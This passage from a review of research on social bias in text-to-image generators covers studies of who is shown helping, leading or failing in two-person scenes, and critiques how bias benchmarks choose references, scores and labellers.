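Early averaging kept the requested gender in at least 95% of pictures, but it acts on the layout and has much less effect on details that form later. Before averaging, the gap in expression, clothing and jewellery was about twice as large as the gap in posture, and averaging reduced it by only 13 to 28%. The age gap fell by 29 to 40%. Women wore jewellery slightly more often than before, and perceived skin tone changed in about half of the pairs.

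Some of the improvement came from showing men at work less often. The share of women performing a task rose by 3.4 to 10.2 percentage points, while the share of men doing so fell by 2.2 to 5.8 points. In one pair of pilots, both the man and the woman were posing, which leaves no gap to measure. An audit therefore also needs to report how often men and women are each shown working.

### One person in the frame

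The four generators in the audit are no longer the newest, and Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test any commercial ones. Weinmann and colleagues found differences between platforms, so current products may not behave the same way. The audit also used one sentence pattern in English, two genders, and 20 occupations defined by US statistics. Chakraborty and colleagues used the statistics to show where women are rare or well paid, and didn't compare the poses with photographs of real workers.

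Showing only one person in each picture affects how coders classify what that person is doing. Much of a receptionist's work is greeting people, and much of a doctor's is listening to them. A receptionist pictured alone who looks up to greet a visitor will be smiling at the camera, and a coder may record her as posing. The same smile at a patient across a desk would count as work. So the audit is most convincing for jobs done with tools, such as mopping or cooking, and less so for jobs that consist mainly of dealing with other people.

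## Whom do generators show leading, helping and being helped?

If the receptionist's visitor were also in the picture, a coder could see whom the receptionist was smiling at. When there are two people, a researcher can also ask who is shown leading, helping or being helped. The few studies that have done so cover doctors treating children, pairs of workers, bystanders at accidents, short stories about two people, and a war.

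### Black doctors and white children

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, the social scientist who also interviewed the charity photographers, tried with Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens to reverse the familiar picture of a white doctor helping African children. They gave Midjourney 5.1, a commercial generator released that May, prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children".

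*AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, an NPR report published by Michigan Public, describes tests in which Midjourney was asked to show Black African doctors with suffering white children. Midjourney could generate either group alone but failed to show them together, even after the team specified that the doctors were handing out food, vaccines or medicine. The children came out Black almost every time, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images.

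The team also asked for pictures of traditional African healers helping white children. Of 152 results, 25 showed white men in beads and brightly printed cloth. Only one picture in the experiment showed a Black figure tending a white child, and the child was shirtless and wore several bead necklaces, which Alenichev called a caricature of African dress. Chakraborty and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their single-figure pictures, where a man requested as a hairdresser was shown in a barbershop.

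The Ethox Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, writes that the team unwittingly made hundreds of pictures of white saviours and suffering Black people. Based on the estimate, most of them probably showed suffering Black people without a white saviour. The doctor was white instead of Black in about 6% of the pictures, while the children were Black instead of white in nearly all of them.

Alenichev told NPR that this was not a rigorous study. The failure has several possible causes. Midjourney may have learned the stereotype from photographs. The word "African" may have led it to set the scene in Africa, where most children are Black. Or it may have been bad at matching two descriptions to the right people. A prompt for a doctor in a green coat treating children in red shirts would have tested the last explanation, but neither account mentions such a control.

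In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) asked Midjourney for "doctors help children in Africa" and got an image with an elephant as the doctor. They argue that such results are a predictable product of the millions of stereotyped real images on the web.

In *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, Sadki (2026) reports on a panel where Alenichev described a later stage of these trials. A complex prompt finally produced the reversed scene, but as the team made further versions, the doctor became white again and the children Black. Sadki gives no counts and doesn't name the version of Midjourney, so the account is weak evidence about current generators.

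### Two jobs in one picture

For *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, first released in 2024 and published in 2025, Yixin Wan and Kai-Wei Chang ran a larger and more controlled test. They chose 20 occupations that people associate with men, such as carpenter and CEO, and 20 associated with women, such as librarian and secretary. They asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to show "one" of the first kind and "one" of the second in the same picture, with one on the left and the other on the right. Running every pair in both orders gave 800 prompts. Because the positions were fixed, coders did not have to work out who was the CEO and who was the assistant.

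Three online workers from the United States or Britain labelled each person's appearance as feminine or masculine. They agreed closely, with a chance-corrected score of 0.89 for the two-person pictures. Each person who matched the stereotype for the job then counted as +1 and everyone else as −1:

$$SS = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i, \qquad t_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if person } i \text{ matches the stereotype} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

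The percentage of people who matched is (100 + SS) / 2, so a score of 0 means that half matched and a score of 100 means that all did. For comparison, Wan and Chang also asked for each occupation alone, three times.

| DALL-E 3 | Score, one person | Share matching | Score, two people | Share matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs associated with men | −30.0 | 35% | 49.7 | 75% |
| Jobs associated with women | 50.0 | 75% | 45.0 | 73% |
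| All occupations | 10.0 | 55% | 47.4 | 74% |

The overall score rose from 10.0 to 47.4, entirely because of the jobs associated with men, since the score for the jobs associated with women fell by five points. About two in three of the carpenters and CEOs that DALL-E 3 drew alone were women, compared with one in four of those it drew beside a librarian or a secretary.

For single figures, the generator drew women most of the time in both kinds of job. The score was low because the two errors partly cancelled out, not because the generator treated the two kinds of job alike. In the paired pictures, women made up about 49% of the people, so a demographic count would have found near-perfect balance, but they held about a quarter of the jobs associated with men and nearly three quarters of the others.

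But most of these pairs, such as a carpenter and a librarian, have no working relationship in which one gives the other orders. Wan and Chang therefore ran a second test with 216 pictures of people from the same workplace, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The pattern was weaker in this test.

| DALL-E 3 | Score, one person | Share matching | Score, two people | Share matching |
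|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior posts, men expected | −27.8 | 36% | 20.4 | 60% |
| Junior posts, women expected | 37.0 | 69% | 17.6 | 59% |
| All posts | 4.6 | 52% | 19.0 | 59% |

The power score measures who holds the senior job title. A picture in which a woman manager takes notes while her male assistant talks would lower the score, although many viewers would see the man as in charge. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* has the same limit. Its audit of generated hospital staff found the least variety in the most senior posts, where the generators mostly drew light-skinned men, but a person's post doesn't show how they treat junior staff.

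Wan and Chang also tried to remove the bias. When they added a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone can hold either post regardless of gender, the power score went from 19.0 to −11.1, meaning the pictures now leaned against the stereotype. They got better results by having an AI model judge whether a batch of pictures was biased and write extra instructions for the generator. This lowered the occupation score to 2.0 and the power score to 5.1.

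Wan and Chang scored only DALL-E 3 on pairs, and it is now an old system. Their result still shows that a low score on pictures of one person doesn't guarantee a low score on pictures of two.

### Who steps in during an emergency

In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) coded what the people in each picture do, which Wan and Chang did not. Emergencies suit this because someone is in danger and someone else either helps or doesn't. The six scenes were a drowning by a river, a fall on a subway platform, a fall on a city street, an apartment fire, a car accident and a flood. The prompts asked for the "visible reaction and behavior" of a nearby person but left out words such as "helping" or "rescuing", so they didn't specify whether that person helped.

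Seven generators, including GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 5 and FLUX.2-pro, made ten pictures for each of 60 prompts describing emergencies, 4,200 in all. Some prompts left the nearby person undescribed, and others specified a gender, an age or a region of origin. The researchers added 1,050 pictures of matching scenes without an emergency.

Three AI judges labelled the person in crisis and the nearest bystander in each picture, and the majority label was used. A bystander counted as helping if they reached towards the person, supported them, used rescue equipment, called for assistance or made a phone call. Looking alarmed or turning towards the victim was not enough. On 400 pictures, the AI labels matched those of four human coders 88.2% of the time on average, without correcting for chance agreement. Agreement on physical intervention was equal for men and women, but agreement on posture was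 about nine points higher for one gender than for the other.

When the prompt described nobody, 85.7% of the people in crisis were men, and so were 69.0% of the nearest bystanders. Older people made up only 7.9% of the victims and 3.4% of the bystanders. The researchers turned these shares into a Demographic Bias Score, which is the average distance from equal shares:

$$\text{DBS} = \frac{|p_1 - 1/n| + \dots + |p_n - 1/n|}{n}$$

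Here $n$ is the number of groups and $p_i$ is the share of group $i$. For people in crisis, men are 35.7 points above 50% and women 35.7 points below it, so the score is 35.7. For bystanders it is 19.0. The two scores average 27.3, compared with 15.5 in the scenes without an emergency. Adding an emergency to the prompt made the mix of people in the images more uneven. Equal shares may be the wrong baseline if men have more of these accidents in real life.

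Most of the victims were men, contrary to the stereotype of a man rescuing a woman. Men were the majority in both roles because most of the people in the pictures were men. To compare behaviour fairly, the researchers used the prompts that specified who the bystander was.

### How a gap of 5.9 points becomes a score of 2.5

In those pictures, women helped in 55.64% of cases and men in 61.50%, a gap of 5.86 points. Tang and colleagues summarise such gaps with a Help Bias Score, which first rescales the rates so that they add up to 1:

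$$r_i = \frac{h_i}{h_1 + \dots + h_n}, \qquad \text{HBS} = \frac{|r_1 - 1/n| + \dots + |r_n - 1/n|}{n}$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of group $i$ shown helping, and $r_i$ is its rescaled value. The two rates add up to 117.14. Women's rate is 47.5% of that total (55.64 / 117.14), and men's is 52.5%. Each is 2.5 points from an even split, so the score is 2.50.

The rescaling makes the score depend on how common helping is. If women had helped in 5.64% of the pictures and men in 11.50%, the gap would still be 5.86 points, but the score would be 17.1, because men would be helping about twice as often as women. This is a sensible way to measure a relative difference, but a reader who takes 2.50 for a gap in percentage points will think the difference is less than half its real size.

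The score also makes age look less important than it is.

| Attribute | Share shown helping | Widest gap | Help Bias Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women 55.6%, men 61.5% | 5.9 points | 2.50 |
| Age | Young 55.6%, middle-aged 61.6%, older 64.9% | 9.3 points | 1.85 |
| Skin tone | Light 62.8%, medium 62.3%, dark 66.9% | 4.6 points | 0.99 |

The gap between young and older people is wider than the gap between women and men, although Tang and colleagues conclude that gender shows the most bias and age a weaker disparity. Their age score is lower because it averages over three groups, and the middle-aged are close to the average. Comparing only young and older people with the same formula would have given an age score of 3.85.

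Their text also describes middle-aged people as the most likely helpers, although their figures show the highest rate for older people. The rates for women and for young people are identical to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The gender gap may be partly due to chance. The prompts that named a gender produced 420 pictures each across the seven generators. If the rates are based only on those pictures, the margin of error on the gap is about 6.6 points, so the true gap could be zero. But the researchers sorted people by how they looked in the pictures, so the age and region prompts may have added to the totals, which would make the margin smaller. The researchers report no margins of error.

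Differences between generators are larger. Seedream 5 had a gender score of 22.5, which means one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 1.95, which means one gender helped about 8% more often. With 60 pictures per gender, a generator that treated men and women alike would still score around 3 by chance, so only the higher scores are informative.

The seven generators' scores average 7.59, three times the score of 2.50 for their pooled pictures. The most likely reason is that women helped more than men in some generators' pictures and less in others, so pooling the pictures cancelled part of the difference. The score doesn't record the direction of each gap, so readers can't tell which generators showed women helping more and which showed men helping more. Anyone choosing a generator for a safety leaflet would need to know this.

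The groups also differed in how they helped. The researchers compared each group's mix of actions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two mixes are identical. If women always phoned for help and men always physically intervened, the Help Bias Score would be 0 because both groups would help in every picture, but the divergence would be high. In the real pictures, the largest difference between men and women was in physical intervention.

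Tang and colleagues also tried to even out the behaviour. They chose pictures in which men and women acted alike and used them to train a small addition to the prompt, leaving the generator unchanged. On FLUX.1-dev, this cut the Help Bias Score by 78% but the divergence by only 19%. Women and men then helped at similar rates, but still mostly in different ways. On Qwen-Image-2512, the score fell by 16% and the divergence by 23%.

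### Why the truck driver failed

A single picture rarely shows why someone isn't helping. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) compared photographs with storyboards and four-panel comics, which can show causes and consequences. They adapted 140 short stories from a bias test for language models, half in English and half in Korean. Each story involves two people and leaves open which of them did what. In one, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to raise money for their church. One runs several events well, while the other mixes up dates and forgets tasks.

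A picture counted as biased if it matched the stereotype, here by showing the truck driver failing. It counted as counter-biased if it showed the optometrist failing, and as neutral if a viewer couldn't tell. Four of the researchers split the coding, with only one looking at each picture, but their agreement on a trial sample of 390 was nearly perfect (kappa 0.98).

Of the photographs from the four commercial generators, 25.9% were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. This can be checked by averaging the biased and neutral shares that their appendix lists for each generator and language, although the averages give slightly different totals.

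| Format | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of the pictures that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26.4% | 11.1% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Storyboard | 36.9% | 25.3% | 37.8% | 59% |
| Comic | 44.3% | 37.5% | 18.2% | 54% |

Counter-biased pictures increased even faster than biased ones. Comics have to show who failed, so few of them are neutral, and both biased and counter-biased pictures become more common. The comics that took a side were split close to evenly. In English, 42% of comics were biased and 41% were counter-biased. Photographs had the strongest lean on this measure, though it was visible in only about a third of them.

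The reasons the stories gave for failure make the comics look even worse. When the truck driver let the church down, the pictures showed confusion, struggle or incompetence, but when the optometrist did, they showed a busy schedule or a heavy workload. The coding scheme records the pictures of the optometrist failing as counter-biased, although the excuse protects the optometrist's reputation.

Another story had a blind person and a nurse, one of whom relied heavily on others. When it was the blind person, the pictures showed physical help with everyday tasks. When it was the nurse, they showed a woman who was emotionally vulnerable or dependent on a man. Both had the same role, so coders would see the difference only if they also recorded the kind of help each person received.

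Park and colleagues give these as examples and don't count how often they occurred, so it isn't clear whether optometrists usually get an excuse. But their small trial with video generators had a similar result. In one clip, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver failed.

The two open generators, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced neutral pictures 93.6% of the time, mainly because they often left out the details of the story. A generator can therefore look fair simply because it can't draw the scene. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, matched the human labels on only 69.5% of the commercial generators' pictures. Judging who failed, and how, was much harder for it than judging whether someone in a picture is looking at the camera, the question on which the two AI judges in the POSE audit agreed most often.

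### Soldiers who do little

Generated pictures can also leave out helping altogether. *Memory of the multitude and representation in AI-generated images of war* (Laba, Roman and Parmelee, 2025) examines 200 pictures of the Russia-Ukraine war, collected on one day in August 2024 from Midjourney 6.1, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The 23 prompts were either neutral or written from a Ukrainian or Russian point of view. Of the 156 pictures with people, 66% showed soldiers, who were mostly male, adult and conventionally attractive. The pictures rarely showed death, injury, refugees or suffering children.

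The researchers coded 145 of the 200 pictures as static, meaning that nobody was engaged in an activity, although 44 pictures had no people in them. Soldiers and civilians typically gazed at the destruction without strong emotion. Only one of the 20 pictures of Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky showed the leader doing something. These pictures would provide few cases for a count of who helps whom, as did the magazines that mostly showed models alone.

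Company rules probably explain part of this. Stable Diffusion produced pictures for every prompt, but Firefly returned none for more than half, and the pictures it did return often placed people in peaceful landscapes. Midjourney showed Zelensky's role in the war from a Ukrainian point of view but produced no pictures of Putin's role. An audit should report such gaps, because a generator that blocks the prompts most likely to show suffering will appear to avoid stereotypes about who suffers.

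Laba and colleagues contrast the clean look of these pictures with press photographs, citing a study in which 23 to 30% of British newspapers' pictures of the 2006 Israel-Lebanon war were graphic. The contrast is weaker for the war the prompts were about. The team also cites research that found wounded or dead people in only 1 to 2% of the images on Russian and Ukrainian news sites, which would be at most about four in a set of 200.

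The coding scheme borrows the idea of social distance from Kress and van Leeuwen, so "distance" means how close the camera seems to be to the subject, not how far apart the people in a picture stand. Viewers were closer to Zelensky, who usually appeared in close-up, than to Putin, who appeared in medium shots.

### Touch, gaze and who helps whom

Researchers have described touch in generated pictures more often than they have counted it. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, van Kolfschooten and Pilottin (2024) asked DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 5 for ordinary hospital scenes. The nurses were always women who held patients' hands and comforted them without giving any medical treatment, except when the prompt asked for a critical care nurse, who was shown as a man doing more complex work. In one picture, a male department head rested a hand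 on a female intern's shoulder, which the researchers found paternalistic. People receiving elderly care always looked up at the professional.

These observations are close to what a coder would want to know about the hospital room, but they are based on four pictures per prompt from each generator. The researchers describe the test as an illustration. Both generators are also several versions old.

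*When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) treats inconsistencies in where people look as a clue that a picture is generated. Its test set was built from photographs of people looking at each other, so it can't show whether generators make women look at men more often than the reverse. But if the eyes of two generated people often fail to meet properly, coders studying that question will have trouble deciding who is looking at whom and will need an "unclear" category.

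A more basic gap is that Tang and colleagues report the genders of victims and bystanders separately, not how they were paired. Since 14.3% of the victims were women and 69.0% of the bystanders were men, a woman in crisis with a man beside her could have appeared in anywhere from 0% to 14.3% of the pictures. If the two genders were independent, the figure would be about 10%, against 27% for a man in crisis with a woman beside him. Finding the actual figures would require the picture-by-picture labels, not just the published totals. Alenichev's test did look at particular pairs, but without a systematic design.

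| What happens between the people | Evidence from generated pictures |
|---|---|
| Who holds the senior post | Counted by Wan and Chang in one generator |
| Whether a bystander helps | Counted by Tang and colleagues in seven generators |
| Who fails or depends on others | Counted by Park and colleagues, but not the reasons given |
| Who helps whom, by group | Only informal estimates for Midjourney 5.1 |
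| Who touches whom, and how | Examples only |
| Who looks at whom | Examples only |
| How close people stand to each other | No count in these studies |
| Who speaks and who listens | No count in these studies |

Most of the scenes also involve two people, or treat everyone else as background. Tang and colleagues record only the victim and the nearest bystander, so a picture of a man pulling someone from the river while four women watch from the bank would get the same codes as one in which he is alone with the victim. The hospital conversation has three people, and this method would be most likely to miss the nurse who stands by.

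## What do current benchmarks compare generated people with?

A researcher who says that the nurse in the hospital scene stands by too often has to decide how often would be right. Designers of benchmarks, which are fixed tests that researchers can run on many generators, have to make the same decision about whatever they count. Most benchmarks count who appears. Their designers choose such different standards that the same pictures can look badly biased on one benchmark and nearly fair on another.

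### The five parts

A benchmark of this kind consists of a list of prompts, the pictures a generator makes from them, a labeller that records what each picture shows, a reference to compare those labels with, and a score for the difference. For example, a labeller, human or AI, might mark 95 of 100 people generated from the prompt "a nurse" as women. The generator would be 45 percentage points off if the reference were equal shares of men and women, but only 7 points off if it were a labour survey in which 88% of nurses were women.

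The *BiasIG* benchmark (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) aims to cover occupations, personal traits and social relations in a single test. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami et al., 2026) tests whether a job still looks the same when the prompt puts the worker in an unrelated setting, such as a doctor exercising in a park. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao et al., 2025) introduces a Social Stereotype Index, which counts the stereotypes in each picture.

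| | BiasIG | ContextBias | Social Stereotype Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 47,040, such as "a nurse" or "a male nurse" | 1,656, covering 92 occupations | 100, such as "a photo of a French person" |
| Pictures per prompt | 8 from each generator | 10 from each generator | 4 from each generator |
| Labeller | A small AI model trained further on photographs of faces | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o |
| Reference | World population and US labour statistics | Nothing outside the pictures | A list of questions about stereotypes |
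| Score | How closely the shares match the reference | How often the same label recurs | Share of the questions answered "yes" |
| Prompts that name two people | 11 sets of social relations | None | None |

BiasIG uses an AI model to label its pictures because there are about three million of them, with eight generators each producing eight pictures per prompt.

### Mostly one person per prompt

Barve and colleagues took 34 of their prompts from ViSAGe, an earlier benchmark of national stereotypes. All 34 follow the pattern "a photo of a [nationality] person", so a second person appears only if the generator adds one. The ContextBias prompts also name an activity and a place, and some activities could involve a patient or a customer, but Kolli and colleagues say they did not study interaction between people.

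BiasIG includes prompts for pairs of people that specify who stands on the left, as Wan and Chang's did. All eight generators had trouble with these prompts. They could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife, but failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife. This resembles the failure Alenichev's team found in Midjourney, except that here the same prompt with the races swapped served as a control.

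The labeller then records each person's sex, age and race, but not what they are doing. An image of a husband shouting at his wife would score the same as one of him cooking with her.

The Social Stereotype Index comes a little closer to measuring relations between people, because two of its three question lists cover whether the picture suggests superiority or inferiority. The list for occupations does not. This omission matters because Barve and colleagues lowered the scores by having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to avoid stereotypes, and the rewritten prompts often produced groups. The average score for occupations fell from 0.35 to 0.11. "A CEO" had produced a white man in a suit, and the rewritten prompt produced a diverse group around a conference table. None of the nine questions for occupations covers who in that group is running the meeting.

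### Four kinds of reference

Equal shares for each group are the simplest reference, since they need no data. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, treat a generator as fair if it draws as many men as women whenever the prompt leaves gender open. Tang and colleagues, in their study of emergencies, apply the same rule to gender, three age groups and three skin tones. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) accepts the rule for men and women, who each make up about half the population, but not for every group. Equal numbers of same-sex and different-sex couples, for example, would match neither reality nor any obvious social goal. The paper also mentions Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate images of Black German soldiers in the Second World War because of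 an effort to make its images more diverse.

Official statistics avoid that problem, but researchers still have to choose which statistics to use. Luo and colleagues compare occupations with American labour data and everything else with the world's population, and call both practical proxies rather than universal targets. The choice can change how generators rank. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), women made up 0% of the pictures of "a scientist" from Stable Cascade, 4% from Stable Diffusion XL, 32% from Emu and 76% from DALL-E. If the target is 50% women, DALL-E comes second, behind Emu. If the reference were a labour survey with 30% women, DALL-E would come last, behind Stable Cascade, which generated no women.

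Generated pictures can correlate strongly with labour statistics and still exaggerate gender imbalances. For example, a generator that drew only men in jobs that are 70% male, and no men in jobs that are 30% male, would correlate strongly with the labour data. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) therefore reports both the correlation between the share of men in 75 professions and their share in generated pictures, which is 0.87, and the gap in percentage points, against American and global figures. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, found that the share of women in generated pictures came within five percentage points of the American figure for only eight of 43 occupations with DALL-E 2, and seven with an early version of Stable Diffusion.

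World population also has a drawback as a reference, because it isn't the obvious target for images of a particular place, such as a hospital in Oslo or Nairobi. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compares the faces that eight generators drew with world population estimates, and reports that three of them drew white faces more than 80% of the time, against about 11% of people in the real world. That share would be too high by any reasonable reference.

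Benchmarks can compare generated people with real photographs when no statistics exist. No census records how attractive people are, so *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs of real people, using three AI models trained on attractiveness ratings from different populations. A benchmark of interaction would probably need photographs for the same reason, though a photograph of people in a hospital ward reflects more of the photographer's and editors' choices than a photograph of a face does.

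### What people want to see

The remaining kind of reference is what the people depicted say they want. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers worked with a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation of people of short stature and an American organisation of little people. Each had built a library of 400 photographs of its own community, with descriptions. The researchers gave 100 descriptions from each library to three generators, and a leader chosen by each organisation rated the resulting images from 1 to 5.

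Common automatic scores hardly matched the leaders' judgments. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, reached between 0.02 and 0.13. An AI model trained on each leader's own ratings reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50. It beat every other automatic score, although its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The leaders' judgments also vary. When the leader of the Kenyan vision-impairment organisation rated pictures a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54).

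A reference of this kind doesn't show how common anything is. The Kenyan organisation wants pictures of blind students in class and at work, because many people there believe that educating blind children is pointless when they have few job prospects. Pictures that fully satisfied the organisation might overstate how many blind Kenyans have jobs. Charities' guidelines on empowerment have the same effect, but in their case the charity decides how people should look.

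The 17 people Barve and colleagues interviewed said they valued diversity, but they often found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had in mind. A benchmark that used ordinary users' expectations as its reference would therefore reward stereotypes.

### The same pictures scored twice

The emergency pictures show how much depends on this choice. Tang and colleagues scored their 85.7% share of men among the people in crisis against equal shares, but their formula works with any reference:

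$$\text{Score} = \frac{|p_{m} - q_{m}| + |p_{w} - q_{w}|}{2}$$

Here $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men and women in the pictures, and $q_m$ and $q_w$ are the shares in the reference. As an invented example, suppose injury records showed that 75% of the people hurt in such emergencies were men. The bystanders could still be half men and half women, since anyone might be passing.

| | Equal shares for both roles | 75% men among people in crisis, equal shares among bystanders |
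|---|---|---|
| People in crisis (85.7% men) | 35.7 | 10.7 |
| Nearest bystanders (69.0% men) | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Average for emergencies | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Matching scenes without an emergency | 15.5 | 15.5 |

Using the invented reference lowers the score for people in crisis by more than two thirds. It also removes one of Tang and colleagues' main results, that an emergency makes the mix of men and women more uneven. In the right-hand column, emergencies score slightly lower than ordinary scenes.

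The choice of reference matters because accidents don't affect everyone equally. More men than women drown in most countries, and old people are especially likely to be hurt in falls. A reference based on injuries could explain part of the male majority but make the age results look worse, since two of the six scenes were falls and few of the people in crisis were old. Tang and colleagues used the World Health Organization's list of common injuries to help choose their scenes, but took no figures from it on who gets injured. Nobody could properly rescore the published 85.7%, because it pools all six scenes and each would need its own reference.

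Even with better injury records, the choice of reference would depend on how the images are used. A newspaper illustrating a report on drowning has reason to match the records. The publisher of a water safety leaflet might prefer to show equal numbers of boys and girls, because parents who only see pictures of boys in danger may watch their daughters less closely.

### References hidden in the formula

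ContextBias seems to avoid the problem, since Kolli and colleagues compare a generator only with itself. Their main score measures how concentrated the labels are:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible labels and $H(p)$ is the entropy of their shares, which is highest when every label is equally common. A generator that draws nurses as women 99% of the time scores 0.92 for gender, and one that draws equal numbers of men and women scores 0. The formula uses equal shares as the baseline for clothes and lighting as well as for gender. But few people would want a generator to show firefighters equally often in every kind of clothing, and Kolli and colleagues warn that a high score may reflect what an occupation really looks like.

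Their comparison between settings is more informative than any single score. Nurses were women in 99% of the pictures and dancers were women in at least 98%, whether the prompt gave no setting, a fitting one or an unrelated one. When the researchers pooled all occupations, the average score across the benchmark rose from 0.45 without a setting to 0.50 in unrelated settings. When they scored each occupation separately and then averaged the results, it fell from 0.72 to 0.69. In unrelated settings, the occupations became more like one another, while each occupation became slightly more varied.

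BiasIG has an explicit reference, but its formula makes large deviations look small. It treats the generated shares $p$ and the reference shares $q$ as two arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert} + 1\right)$$

A perfect match scores 1, which Luo and colleagues report as 100. Shares can't be negative, so the arrows never point in opposite directions and the score can't fall below 50. If the reference is half men and half women, a generator that draws only men still scores 85. The 85.7% male figure from the emergencies would score 91 against equal shares and 99 against the invented 75%. The eight generators' overall scores, which average sex, age and race, ran from 82 to 89, but a score of 82 does not mean that a generator is mostly fair.

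### When the labeller is wrong

All of these scores rely on a labeller that infers gender, age and race from how someone looks. Lyu and colleagues tested seven automatic gender labellers on 6,000 pictures from three generators. Two people had already labelled the same pictures by hand and agreed well (kappa 0.86). Every automatic labeller was more accurate for men than for women. The last column below shows what four of them would report for a generator that drew exactly 50 men and 50 women.

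| Labeller | Correct on men | Correct on women | Men it would report out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 54 |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 55 |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 59 |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 61 |

If Face++ labelled the images, a perfectly even generator would seem to favour men by about 21 points. MiVOLO misclassified almost a fifth of the women, yet of the seven classifiers it came closest to the human labellers' overall bias score, probably because its mistakes cancelled out. Misclassifying women as men exaggerates the skew for prompts that mostly yield men and hides some of it for prompts that mostly yield women. An accurate overall score can therefore hide errors on individual prompts, and those errors would not cancel out for a researcher studying only nurses.

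Lyu and colleagues also classed pictures with several people as "low-quality", because their labellers couldn't tell who the main subject was. The improved labeller they propose throws out a picture if the second-largest person takes up more than half as much of the frame as the largest. That makes sense for their prompts, which asked for "one real person", but it would discard most pictures of the hospital scene in which the doctor and the nurse were talking face to face.

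Skin tone results depend on how the groups are defined. Tang and colleagues' AI judges placed each person on a ten-point scale, and the researchers grouped points 1 to 3 as light, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as dark. Someone standing in the shadow of a burning building could be scored 7 instead of 6 and change group. The equal-shares reference also depends on the cutoffs, because the expected share is a third for each group, however many points the group covers. Luo and colleagues used four racial categories instead, arguing that race involves more than skin colour, and left out Latino people because they can look many different ways. The two benchmarks' results on "race" and "skin tone" are therefore not comparable.

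Judging behaviour is harder still. Tang and colleagues' AI judges matched human coders on posture in 83% of cases, and agreement was 9.2 percentage points higher for one gender than for the other. If men and women each leaned towards the victim in half the pictures, and the judges' only errors were to code 12% of all men and 21% of all women as upright when they were leaning in, the judges would report that 38% of men and 29% of women lean in, a false nine-point gap. The real errors probably went in both directions, so the false gap would be smaller. But a posture difference of a few points between men and women proves little until the researchers report which way the judges err for each gender.

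An AI judge's accuracy can also change partway through a study. When two members of Barve's team checked GPT-4o's answers about pictures of adjectives such as "rude" or "smart", they judged 79% correct before the prompts were rewritten and 93% afterwards. Some of the fall in the stereotype score for those pictures may come from GPT-4o making fewer mistakes. GPT-4o also helped write the questions and rewrote the prompts, so if it overlooked some kind of stereotype, that could affect all three steps, and only the human check would catch it.

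### Generators that ignore the prompt

A generator that drew a random adult whatever the prompt would score perfectly against equal shares of men and women, because half of its nurses and half of its builders would be men. It would also pass a test for depiction bias, because it would show men and women in the same way. Comparing its images with labour statistics would reveal the problem, because most real nurses are women.

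Naik and Nushi found that Stable Diffusion ignored requests for a particular gender, race or age more often than DALL-E 2 did, yet drew a wider range of ages when the prompt left age open. Of the eight generators in BiasIG, PixArt-Σ had the worst score on neutral prompts but most reliably followed prompts that named a sex, age or race. Both results show that a ranking based only on neutral prompts can be almost the reverse of one based on instructions, though neither shows that weak generators look fair because they are weak. Luo and colleagues sensibly report scores for the two kinds of prompt separately.

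The danger is greater for interactions, as with the open generators that left out the details of Park and colleagues' stories. In this invented example, two generators each make 100 pictures of the hospital conversation.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures in which someone is clearly speaking | 90 | 20 |
| Man speaking | 63 | 14 |
| Woman speaking | 27 | 6 |
| Gap, counted over all 100 pictures | 36 points | 8 points |
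| Men's share of the speakers | 70% | 70% |

When bias is measured over all the pictures, Generator A looks more than four times as biased as Generator B, although men do the same share of the talking in both sets. A benchmark should report both the share of pictures that show the requested scene and the split among those pictures. Even then, Generator B's 20 successes may be unrepresentative, because a weak generator is most likely to succeed with the arrangements that were most common in its training data.

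Some of the emergency pictures failed in this way, with either no bystander or a bystander who was also in danger. Tang and colleagues show examples but don't say how many each generator produced.

### Pictures made from the captions of photographs

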